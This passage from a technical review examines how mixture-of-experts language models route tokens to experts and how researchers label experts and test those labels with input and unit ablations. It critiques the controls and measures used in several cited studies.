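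Routing for the same token differed systematically with the maths problem or the reasoning-effort setting. When a Qwen model answered ten maths problems, fewer than 5 per cent of an answer's nearest neighbours in routing at the end marker came from a different problem. At the marker that opens the final response in gpt-oss, fewer than 1 per cent of nearest neighbours came from a different reasoning-effort setting.

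The router's input is the vector at the token before the one being produced. That earlier token may differ between answers, so this does not show that the same input token goes to different experts. The gpt-oss marker is three tokens long, and for its later tokens the preceding token is always the same, so differences in routing there must come from context.

That context could be the surrounding words or the marker's position rather than meaning. Answers to different problems contain different words and numbers. A model set to low effort usually writes less, so the marker comes earlier, and previous experiments showed that a token's vector contains information about its position.

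Chen and colleagues also compared responses to the same problem, which removes the differences between problems. Responses with similar routing over the 16 tokens starting at the marker that opens the answer tended to give the same final answer. Agreement was 0.86 on science questions and 0.54 and 0.59 on two sets of maths problems, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Those 16 tokens can include the answer itself, so some of the agreement probably comes from its written form. But routing at the marker alone, before any of the answer appears, was also informative about the final answer.

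### Experts with narrow tasks

Herbst and colleagues argue that each expert performs a narrow task, rather than following tokens or broad subjects. They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

For each expert, they found the 40 passages, each 32 tokens long, in which the expert made its largest single contribution, measured as the size of its output times its routing weight. The language model Gemini 3 Flash read 20 of these passages and the next tokens that the expert made more likely, then wrote a one-sentence label for the expert. The table gives some of the results.

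| Expert | What the label describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1, expert 57 | chemical and biological suffixes | "-amine", "-ium" |
| OLMoE, layer 4, expert 3 | patents and legal citations | "Case v. State", "claim" |
| ERNIE, layer 15, expert 0 | coordination in a sentence | "and", "or" |
| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | closing code in LaTeX, a typesetting language | closing brackets |
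| Qwen3, layer 44, expert 12 | Iranian administrative geography | provinces, counties, districts |

Some of these labels describe form and others describe subjects, but the examples do not always show which of the two an expert responds to. Herbst and colleagues classify the expert for patents and law as semantic, yet legal citations also have a distinctive format. If this expert responded only to abbreviations such as "v." and "Pat.", its top passages would look much the same.

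None of the experts described in the study's main text has a label about numbers. Numerals and digits are among the 58 concepts in a separate test, which measures how well one or a few neurons inside an expert can identify a concept. The test can find a digit neuron inside an expert, but it uses only tokens that the router has already sent to that expert, so it cannot show that the router selects the expert for digits.

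In that test, a single neuron from an expert usually identified a concept better than a single neuron from an ordinary feed-forward layer. This result is part of the case for treating whole experts as coherent units. But the researchers chose the best neurons from every layer and every expert, which gave the mixture-of-experts models more candidates. OLMoE has about 1.05 million expert neurons, compared with about 350,000 neurons in OLMo-7B, the ordinary model it was tested against.

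### How good are the labels?

Gemini 3 Flash validated each label by judging whether it fitted ten more of the expert's top passages and ten passages from other experts in the same layer. Most labels scored above 0.8, and many in Qwen3 scored above 0.9, but always answering yes would score 0.67. The expert's own passages also came from the same top 40 as those used to write the label, so the score is weak evidence of how well the label fits the many other tokens the expert processes.

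A label can fail by adding a subject or a form that the expert does not depend on. Gemini labelled an expert in layer 24 of Qwen3 as responding to connecting words in philosophical, legal or logical statements, apparently because the expert's passages mentioned Socrates and Murphy's Law. The expert was also active on everyday and technical explanations, and the label scored 0.30. The label for an ERNIE expert required a word such as "this" or "that" before an explanation. Twelve of the 20 passages contained such a word, but the expert also ran without one.

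Herbst and colleagues then tested whether the labels predict an expert's effect on the output. They chose ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers, and Gemini used the labels to write 20 new test cases per expert. Each case has a trigger word, where the expert should run, and a target word, which it should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. The researchers ranked all the experts in the layer by their estimated contribution to the target word.

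In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. First place is good evidence for a label, but a top-eight place is much weaker. OLMoE runs eight experts per token and the other 56 contribute nothing, so any expert that runs and favours the target at all is in the top eight. On test cases written for other experts, the labelled expert was idle 80 per cent of the time, but an average OLMoE expert is idle on 87.5 per cent of tokens anyway.

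The labels contain information about the experts, since first-place rankings would otherwise be rare. But no test case changed the wording without changing the meaning, or vice versa, so a label about a subject could pass even if the expert depended on a phrase typical of that subject.

Herbst and colleagues also base their case for narrow tasks on the tokens that each expert makes more likely. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's distribution over the clusters differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was largest with 5,000 clusters, which they take as a sign of narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But splitting a cluster never reduces this kind of difference, and an expert for biology that favours some biological words over others would also score higher with finer clusters.

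### Unrelated subjects in one expert

Lasy and colleagues disagree that an expert has one describable task. They point out that text covers far more small subjects than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. They argue that an expert's subjects will usually be unrelated, because two subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. For example, they describe one expert that handles both C++ preprocessor commands and herbs and spices, and another that handles both medical conditions and electronic components.

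Their method, RouterInterp, therefore uses the 45 learned features that matter most to an expert's selection, rather than looking for a single theme. For each feature, a language model reads passages where the feature is active, including some where the expert runs and some where it does not. The model then combines its findings into one description. A second model uses that description to predict whether the expert runs in new passages.

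| Basis of the prediction | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of 100 frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels made with the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The third row looks much worse than the scores above 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues reported, but the two tests differ. Lasy and colleagues used all kinds of passages in which an expert ran, while the earlier test used those in which it ran most strongly. Lasy and colleagues also used 15 positive passages for every 85 negative ones and rejected labels that matched a token but not its context. On OLMoE, 19 per cent of the labels made with the earlier method scored zero because they were too narrow.

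RouterInterp's own descriptions are far from complete. One version for gpt-oss-20b had a precision of 0.47, so more than half of its positive predictions were wrong.

Lasy and colleagues take the spread of an expert's 20 best features across about 11 of 50 clusters as evidence that experts combine unrelated subjects. This spread probably overstates how unrelated the subjects are. With 50 clusters for all of language, a broad subject such as medicine could occupy several. The method also assigns each feature to at most one expert, so if two experts handle medicine, each gets only some of the medical features, and features less typical of the expert may fill the rest of its top 20. The clusters also depend on automatic labels, and a feature labelled "herbs and spices" may respond to only a few words.

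A result that does not depend on these labels supports the same conclusion. Each expert receives text from the sections of the Pile in roughly the same proportions as they appear in the whole collection. An expert reserved for law or programming would receive most of its tokens from a few sections.

### Similar vectors, similar experts

Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of specialisation. With the router's weights collected in a matrix P, the gate logits of two tokens with vectors h₁ and h₂ differ by

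P h₁ − P h₂ = P (h₁ − h₂)

If the two vectors are nearly equal, so are the logits, and the same experts will usually run. Different vectors can also have the same logits if they differ only in directions that the router doesn't use. For example, if a logit depends only on the first number in a vector, then (1, 0) and (1, 5) get the same logit. In five models, the researchers found that tokens with similar vectors always had similar logits, but tokens with different vectors sometimes did too.

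According to this account, experts specialise because the model gives related texts similar vectors. This is compatible with routing by meaning, since vectors can represent meaning as well as form. The account also suggests that finding out what an expert responds to is at least as hard as finding out what the vectors represent.

The main evidence that experts do not match human categories comes from solutions by 60 models to 30 problems from a maths competition. Wang and colleagues recorded how three mixture-of-experts models routed these solutions. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 per cent of the selections. They measured the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of experts in both by the number in either.

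Solutions to the same problem by different models had a routing overlap of about 60 per cent. This was no higher than the overlap between one model's solutions to different problems, and well below the overlap between its solutions to the same problem. The model that wrote a solution therefore affected routing about as much as the problem did. Style is one likely reason, since models differ in wording and layout, but they may also solve the same problem by different methods.

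All these problems are competition maths, so their subjects differ only a little. The 60 per cent figure is also not corrected for chance. If each set contains a share q of all experts, two random sets have an expected overlap of about q / (2 − q), which is 33 per cent when q is a half and 60 per cent when q is three-quarters. We would need to know the size of the sets to tell how much the solutions have in common beyond chance.

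In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, the routers selected nearly identical sets of experts for an exam question and a passage about Wimbledon while the model was reading them. The sets diverged once it began to answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that these layers prepare the opening of the response, which is much the same for every prompt. They did not see the effect in a version of ERNIE that does not write out its reasoning, and it was weaker in gpt-oss-20b without the standard chat formatting. An expert's selection rate in a late layer may therefore depend on whether the model is reading or writing.

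### What the router can read

Ye and colleagues found that the part of a token's vector that cannot affect routing holds most of the information about position. It also holds most of the information about language and token identity. The gap between this part and the rest of the vector was again largest in the middle layers and smaller in the first and last ones.

They conclude that routing in the middle of a model bypasses surface features. As with position, some of the gap is probably because the part the router uses is so much smaller. Surface features can also influence routing in a later layer. The part that has no effect on routing in one layer predicted the next layer's first-choice expert 65 to 75 per cent of the time, because each layer transforms the vector before the next router receives it. For example, a digit that doesn't affect routing in layer 10 could still affect it in layer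 11.

Ye and colleagues argue that individual experts mix unrelated things and that a token's path, the sequence of first-choice experts it takes through several layers, is easier to interpret. They recorded paths through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens. Tokens with identical paths often had related meanings but no letters in common. For example, "overseas" shared a path with two Chinese words for the same idea, and "cholesterol" and "sugar" shared one with "grasa", Spanish for "fat". This is good evidence that the combined routing of several layers can follow meaning even when the form changes.

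To check where this pattern comes from, they grouped tokens by each part of the vector separately. When they grouped by the part that affects routing, ten tokens sampled from a group included an average of 4.3 distinct tokens. When they grouped by the other part, the average was 1.1, so all ten were usually the same token.

Another example follows 500 colons through Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons in Python type declarations, before lists and in clock times took visibly different paths, so the token alone does not determine the path. But a colon in a clock time stands between digits, as in "09:30", and one in a type declaration between pieces of code. The paths may depend on these neighbours rather than on the colon's function. Adding colons that stand between digits but have a different function, such as those in ratios and football scores, would help to separate the two explanations.

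### Number experts in a small model

The most detailed evidence on numbers comes from Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*. They trained models of 76 to 84 million parameters, with eight layers and 1,024 tiny experts in each layer. Each expert reads one direction in the token's vector and writes along one direction, much like a single neuron. The router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and selects the experts closest in direction to the token.

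The researchers first checked whether the router merely sorts words by frequency. Grammatical words such as "the" and "were" are common, so a router that separated common words from rare ones would appear to respond to grammar. They compared grammatical words, the 50 most frequent content words (such as "time" and "city"), and less frequent content words. In every layer, the frequent content words lay closer to other content words than to grammatical words. The router also separated 15 pairs of grammatical and content words that were about equally common.

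These controls make frequency an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out token identity. Most words play a grammatical role in every context or in none, so a router that routed each token the same way regardless of context could produce the same separation.

To label the experts, Ternovtsii and Bilak listed the ten words that each expert's output direction favours most. By their own count, these words formed one clear category for about 15 per cent of experts, while 65 per cent had moderately mixed lists. Automatic clustering of the experts found five groups for numbers:

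- small integers from 1 to 9;
- integers from 11 to 18;
- integers from 20 to 30;
- ordinal words, such as "third";
- ordinal suffixes, as in "1st".

The last two groups have related meanings but different written forms, so the experts are divided partly by form. However, the labels describe the words an expert makes more likely, so they are not evidence that the router selects these experts for numbers in the text. An expert that makes "three" more likely may run mainly on words that come before numbers, such as "chapter".

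When the researchers shifted the tokens' positions towards an expert for small integers, the probability of those integers rose by a relative 84 per cent, such as from 5 to 9.2 per cent, and it rose on 18 of 20 prompts. This supports the label as a description of the output, at least for that region of the space, since the shift also makes nearby experts more likely to run. In a separate test, blocking an expert labelled for cardinal numbers had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected it on the test prompts.

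Ternovtsii and Bilak also report that 86 per cent of the experts selected for the word "bank" differed between "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", and conclude that routing is "genuinely semantic". The comparison rests on this one word in two phrases. The model selects four experts at a time, so a 14 per cent overlap means that the two phrases shared one expert out of seven distinct ones. Ternovtsii and Bilak don't compare two phrases about river banks, which might also share only one expert, and the words before "bank" differ completely in the two phrases they use.

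### Unit, layer and measure

Much of the disagreement arises because these studies measure different things.

| Study | What it compares | How it measures the response |
|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | sets of experts in one layer | overlap, corrected for chance |
| Herbst and colleagues | single experts | largest outputs |
| Lasy and colleagues | single experts | whether the expert runs |
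| Wang and colleagues | the most-used experts for a whole text | overlap, not corrected for chance |
| Ye and colleagues | paths through several layers | identical first choices |
| Ternovtsii and Bilak | tiny experts similar to neurons | favoured output words |

A small effect in each layer can look large when measured over a whole path of experts. Suppose a change in a word's sense changes its first-choice expert in 10 per cent of cases in each layer. The routing in any one layer then seems to follow the word, but over nine layers, if the changes are independent, the whole path stays the same in only 0.9⁹ ≈ 39 per cent of cases. The slight differences that Olson and colleagues found in single layers are therefore compatible with the distinct paths that Ye and colleagues report. The size of an expert also matters, because one that works like a single neuron has less room for unrelated functions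 than one with a thousand neurons.

A study of early layers will tend to support routing by token, while a study of middle layers will find more evidence of routing by meaning. In gpt-oss-20b, "apple" kept more of its experts across contexts in the first layer than in later layers. The effect of word sense was largest in the middle layers, where the router also has the least access to token identity. In the last layers, routing may depend more on what the model is about to write.

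The measure helps to explain why Herbst and colleagues find one task while Lasy and colleagues find many. Suppose an expert runs on 1,000 tokens. Its output is large at 50 of them, all closing brackets in LaTeX, and small at the other 950, which come from text on many subjects. The 40 passages with the largest outputs will then all contain LaTeX, and "closes LaTeX brackets" will be an accurate label for the expert's largest contributions. But the label doesn't apply to 95 per cent of the tokens for which the router selects the expert.

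Most of these studies also record which experts run rather than their gate logits. The report on Expert 114 switched to gate logits after its original ratio proved misleading. None of these studies compares an expert's logits on the same text with and without its digits. That test has not yet been run on experts or neurons.

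## Does removing the unit confirm its label?

Suppose an expert passes the tests described so far. The router selects it for new financial texts as well as the original ones, and removing the digits hardly changes its gate logit. We then know something about what the expert responds to, but not whether the model uses the expert's output to predict financial text. To find out, researchers use unit ablation, removing the expert and measuring how much worse the predictions become.

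It is tempting to treat a large loss as proof of the label and no loss as a refutation. Both conclusions can be wrong.

### Responding and mattering

A neuron can respond to finance without affecting the output. Its output vector may be tiny, or later layers may not use the direction it writes to. Other neurons may supply the same information or cancel its contribution.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models that judged whether statements were true or false. They listed neurons and other directions whose output vectors make words such as "true", "false" or "lie" more or less likely. In each model, only one or two neurons reliably supported the correct verdict and accounted for much of it. Some of the others had no effect, and some opposed the correct verdict. In Llama 3 8B, for example, a neuron that makes "lie" and "lying" less likely slightly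 opposed it.

Conversely, a unit can matter greatly even though its label is wrong. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that switching off three neurons, out of more than a billion, made a 72-billion-parameter model fail at every kind of task. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), removing three experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.70 to 59.86, while removing three others raised it only to 8.71. If one of these critical experts were labeled "financial text", removing it could ruin the model's predictions on financial texts and seem to confirm the label.

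The three harmless experts all came from layer 47 and the critical ones from layers 1 to 3, so the layer could explain some of the difference. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) compared experts from the same layers in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The average score on nine tasks was 58.0 without two critical experts and 66.8 without two others. The effect is real, but a loss across such a range of tasks does not support a label about one subject.

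### What replaces a neuron's activation?

Researchers remove a neuron by replacing its activation with another number. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a collection of texts, and resampled ablation uses its activation on a different text.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, distinguish two ways that replacing a neuron's value can damage a model. The model loses the information that the neuron supplied, and the new value may also put later layers in a state they rarely encounter. Only the loss of information is evidence about the neuron's label. The researchers replaced the values of a random half of the neurons in Mistral 7B's attention heads and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly.

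| Replacement value | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.1% |
| The neuron's most common value | 51.3% |
| Mean | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Value from random characters | 27.0% |
| Value from random tokens | 26.1% |
| Value from generated text | 17.9% |

The original activations are missing in every row below the first, so the differences between those rows come from the replacement values. These differences would probably be much smaller for a single neuron.

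Zero means "off" for a neuron that is usually at zero, but it is an extreme value for a neuron whose activation is usually near 3. Ahmad and colleagues put all replacement values on one scale. They take two matched texts, such as a financial sentence and the same sentence about another subject, and calculate

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two texts, and Δ is its activation on the other text minus its activation on the original. Setting v to the original activation gives λ = 1, setting it to the midpoint gives 0, and setting it to the activation from the other text gives −1.

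If a neuron's activation is 4 on the financial sentence and 2 on the other one, the midpoint m is 3 and the difference Δ is −2. Zero ablation gives λ = −3, so it moves the activation three times as far past the midpoint as the other sentence does. If the neuron's overall mean is 3, mean ablation gives λ = 0 for this pair but λ = −2 for a pair with activations of 3.6 and 3.2. With resampled ablation, λ depends on which text the researcher draws.

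The size of a reported effect also depends on λ. Ahmad and colleagues attribute 53 to 57 per cent of the verdict to the one or two main neurons in each model, but they measured this at λ = −1, which reverses the neurons' signal. If the effect is roughly linear, setting the neurons to the midpoint would have produced an effect about half as large.

When a label names a subject, a sensible replacement for the neuron's activation is its activation at the same position in a matched text on another subject. This value is within the neuron's normal range, and substituting it removes whatever the neuron contributes to telling the two subjects apart.

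### Dropping an expert or replacing it

For an expert, the researcher also has to decide what happens to its place in the layer. In the earlier example, four experts have gate logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and two of them run on each token. The table shows three ways to remove Expert A.

| Treatment of Expert A | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
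| Drop its output | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Drop its output and rescale the rest | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclude it before top-k selection | 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

Dropping A's output also removes almost three-quarters of the layer's total weight. The predictions may get worse because the layer's contribution is too small, regardless of what A contributed. Rescaling restores the total but gives B nearly four times its usual weight.

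Excluding A before selection lets C, the next-ranked expert, take its place. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) does this by setting the expert's gate logit to a large negative number. Before interpreting any result, it checks that the router never selects the excluded experts. This method keeps the normal number of experts running, but it measures only how much better A is than C. If C does nearly the same job, performance will drop only slightly, even though the model normally relies on A.

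All three methods change the vector that later layers receive, so later routers may select different experts too. A researcher can exclude this effect by holding the later selections fixed.

### Which controls does a unit ablation need?

If the label "financial text" is right, removing the unit should increase prediction error more on financial texts than on other texts. To test this, the researcher has to remove the unit on both kinds of text and remove a matched unit on the financial texts. The table gives invented increases in prediction error, in nats.

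| | Financial texts | Other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Target expert removed | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Matched expert removed | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The target expert matters to the model, but hardly more for financial texts than for others. Removing it raises the loss on financial texts six times as much as removing the matched expert does, but the difference between the two experts is almost as large on other texts. The selective loss is therefore only (0.30 − 0.05) − (0.28 − 0.04) = 0.01 nats.

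The matched expert should come from the same layer, run on the same tokens, and have a similar routing weight and output size. An expert that doesn't run on those tokens can't serve as a control, because blocking it has no effect. When Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked an expert labelled for time, the predictions on prompts about time changed clearly, while blocking a random expert changed nothing. But only 4 of the 1,024 experts in a layer run on each token, so the random expert would almost always have been idle.

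Random neurons can also be too weak a control, because most have little influence on any prediction. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B that strongly influence the next word, and do so more for some word classes (nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs) than for others. When they disabled the 5,228 neurons they found, the predicted word changed class in 41.2 per cent of cases, compared with 3.6 per cent for the same number of random neurons. A fairer control would be neurons that are equally influential but have no preference for a word class. The researchers also disabled all the neurons together, so they did not test whether the "noun" neurons matter more for nouns than for verbs.

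The choice of texts can mislead researchers here, as it does when they select a unit. Removing a digit expert will harm predictions on annual reports more than on short stories, because annual reports contain more digits. Greater harm on financial texts therefore does not show that the expert handles finance. The researcher should also test the removal on financial texts without digits and on unrelated texts with digits, and report the loss separately for digits and for other words.

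### Do routing statistics predict the effect of removal?

Researchers often label experts by their selection rates and may assume that a frequently selected expert is important. *From Observation to Intervention* tested this assumption in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It used four statistics: an expert's selection rate, its average routing weight when it runs, the size of its activations and their standard deviation. Five layers in each model gave 60 combinations of statistic and layer.

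For each combination, the researchers took 200 token positions from Wikipedia articles and ranked the running experts at each position by the statistic. They set the top-ranked expert's output to zero and recorded the rise in prediction error, then did the same for the lowest-ranked expert. If the statistic reflected importance, removing the top-ranked expert would raise the error more.

None of the 60 combinations showed this reliably, and all the differences were below 0.23 standard deviations. The researchers counted a result only if a t-test and a Wilcoxon test agreed. The Wilcoxon test uses ranks, so a few extreme values affect it less. In one combination, from the last layer of the Qwen model, the difference was 0.222 and passed the t-test after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.002). Its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036, so they classed it as noise.

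The researchers then ranked the experts by their routing weight at the token itself, rather than by an average over many texts. One of 15 tests was significant, in the last layer of OLMoE, with a difference of 0.231 (p = 0.0013). They take this as evidence that their method can detect a real effect. However, the Wilcoxon p-value was 0.019, above the corrected threshold of 0.01 for these tests. If both p-values have to meet the threshold, as in the rejected Qwen case, this result fails too. The difference is also almost the same size as in the Qwen case, so the evidence for routing weight is weak.

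Small effects remain possible for all of the statistics, because the audit's confidence intervals extend about 0.14 on either side. Removing experts also had little effect in much of OLMoE, which left little to predict. In the tested layers from the first to the tenth, removing seven of the eight running experts raised the prediction error by at most 0.083 nats on average, about as much as removing a single expert in the last layer.

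In OLMoE and the Qwen model, removing experts with higher routing weights changed the layer's output more. But a larger change in that output often did not mean a larger change in the model's predictions.

The audit's statistics come from general text, so they don't show whether an expert's selection rate on financial texts predicts how much removing it harms the model on those texts. The audit does show that researchers need to test an expert's importance rather than infer it from how often the expert runs.

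### Removing one expert and forcing a whole path

*What MoE Routing Controls* tested experts by subject in Qwen3-30B-A3B. For 42 prompts about religion, the researchers removed an expert that the router had selected and that was typical of religious words. This lowered the probability of religious words by 0.09 percentage points more than removing an expert of similar output size, with an interval from 0.43 points more to 0.24 points less. The test on clock times could hardly show a loss, because the initial probability was close to 100 per cent. The experiment therefore found no reliable selective loss, but it is weak evidence that the experts do not matter.

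Forcing tokens through a whole path of experts had much larger effects. In each layer, the researchers found the expert that the router most often ranked first for the colon in clock times. They then raised the gate logits of these experts while the model completed Python type declarations, which also contain a colon. The share of digits in the output rose from 8.7 to 79.2 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for a random path.

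Although this path came from clock times, the printed outputs include "188108824081" and "843.01", which are not times. When the researchers repeated the experiment in OLMoE, with the total routing weight held at its normal level, only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. "Digits" therefore describes the path's effect better than "clock time", and the researchers treat it as a path for format.

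A path for religion gives better evidence of meaning. The researchers built it from Chinese words, and it raised the probability of English religious words to about seven times the level under a random path. The Chinese and English words share no tokens, so repetition cannot explain the increase. The probability was still below 1 per cent, and the generated text hardly changed.

The study suggests that digits took over the text because each digit makes another digit more likely. Forcing the clock-time path only at the first generated token raised the share of digits from 8.5 to 21 per cent, and forcing it at the first four tokens raised the share to 60 per cent.

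These experiments show that the experts on a forced path can promote religious words, but not that the model needs them when it writes about religion. The forced experts had a routing weight of about 0.96, while the expert that the router ranks first normally has about 0.42. At a weight of 0.42, the probability of religious words was still 3.45 times its normal level, but the increase was not significant on a second list of words. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared.

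### One expert in Qwen3, a pair in Mixtral

A researcher can also test an expert without removing it, by damaging the input and checking whether restoring the expert's output repairs the prediction. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, used this method on factual prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". They added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which lowered the model's preference for the right answer (Virginia) over a wrong one (Milan). They then restored the output of a whole mixture-of-experts layer, or of one expert, to its value in the undamaged run. They restored the output only at the last token of the prompt and kept the router's selections fixed.

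They chose the layer and the expert using 128 facts and tested them on 128 others. The table shows how much each restoration raised the model's preference for the right answer, measured as a difference in raw scores.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer restored | 0.901 (layer 44) | 0.457 (layer 19) |
| Chosen expert restored | 0.463 (expert 69) | 0.099 (expert 6) |
| Advantage over other running experts in the layer | 0.400 | −0.175 |

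In Qwen3, one expert accounted for about half of the layer's effect. Its effect exceeded that of the active expert with the closest routing weight by 0.459, and by 0.188 when the researchers also scaled both contributions to the same size. Restoring its output from a different fact did not help (−0.032), so the contribution was specific to the fact. The contribution was partial, because the right answer never became the model's first choice in the 128 cases.

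In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other expert running beside it, but restoring both reproduced the layer's effect. Since only two experts run on each token, restoring the pair is close to restoring the whole layer. The pair also beat random pairs by 0.303, but many of those contained idle experts that contribute nothing. In a fairer comparison, limited to experts that were active in either the damaged or the undamaged run, the advantage was 0.176 and still significant. Lu and colleagues caution that the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to the number of experts.

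Even for Qwen3, the expert's label is uncertain. Removing the expert had an average effect of 1.24 on six facts about the administrative region of a place, but only 0.02 on seven facts about genre. With so few cases this is only a hint, but "place names" might be a better label than "facts".

### When other units compensate

Removing a unit often does less harm than its contribution would suggest. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found that the compensation was usually incomplete and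 varied greatly between tokens, and that on some tokens the model did better without the head.

Some of this compensation comes from the rescaling step that precedes the final scores. It divides the token's vector by its size S, and removing a head usually makes the vector smaller. If S′ is the size afterwards, and no other part of the model reacts, the score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · original score + (S/S′) · change in the head's contribution

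For an original score of 15, a lost contribution of 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 per cent change in size offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of the compensation. In the head they examined most closely, zero ablation shrank the vector more consistently than mean or resampled ablation did.

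Ahmad and colleagues argue that the other units may not be reacting to a loss at all. Some units oppose the main neuron even in the intact model, and their opposition weakens when its signal does. The researchers varied the signal in steps and found that another unit's contribution to the verdict changed nearly in a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. The unit contributes −1.0 in the intact model, where λ = 1, and 0.5 when λ falls to 0. A researcher who saw only the removal might call this unit a backup that switched on, although it followed the same rule throughout.

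Of 81 units that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions fairly well at two values in between. On a second task in GPT-2 Small, identifying the indirect object of a sentence, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, all of the opposing kind. But the researchers had chosen the 81 units for their connection with words about truth, and most of the evidence comes from true-or-false verdicts at a single token. Compensation may work differently for other tasks, and the study did not test mixture-of-experts models.

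Other units can compensate for a removed unit, so a model that performs just as well without the unit may still normally use it. Removing several candidate units together can reveal a role they share, as when Ait Hou and Hwa replaced groups of sense-selective neurons. If performance then drops, that supports a claim about the group, but the role of each member remains uncertain.

### Reading the two ablations together

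For a unit labelled "financial text", the table lists the claim that each combination of input-ablation and unit-ablation results allows. "Selective loss" means that removing the unit harms the model's performance on financial texts more than on other texts, and by more than removing a matched unit does.

| | Selective loss | No clear selective loss |
|---|---|---|
| Response survives without digits | The response does not need digits in these texts, and the model uses the unit more for financial texts than for others. | The response does not need digits in these texts. Whether the model uses it for finance is unknown. |
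| Response collapses without digits | The response depends on digits or something removed with them, and the model uses the unit in financial texts. | The response depends on digits or something removed with them. There is no evidence that the model uses it for finance. |

The top left cell supports the label most strongly, but the unit could still respond to dollar signs or formal prose. It could also respond to either digits or finance while the model uses only its response to digits. If removing the unit still causes a selective loss on financial texts without digits, the model's use of the unit does not depend on digits either.

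In the top right cell, the label can still help detect financial text. The report on Expert 114 makes this kind of claim by treating the expert's activity as a sign of a register rather than its cause.

A unit ablation is most likely to mislead in the case shown in the bottom left cell. Removing a digit neuron can badly damage a model's predictions on annual reports, and a researcher who skipped the input ablation could take that damage as proof that the neuron represents finance.
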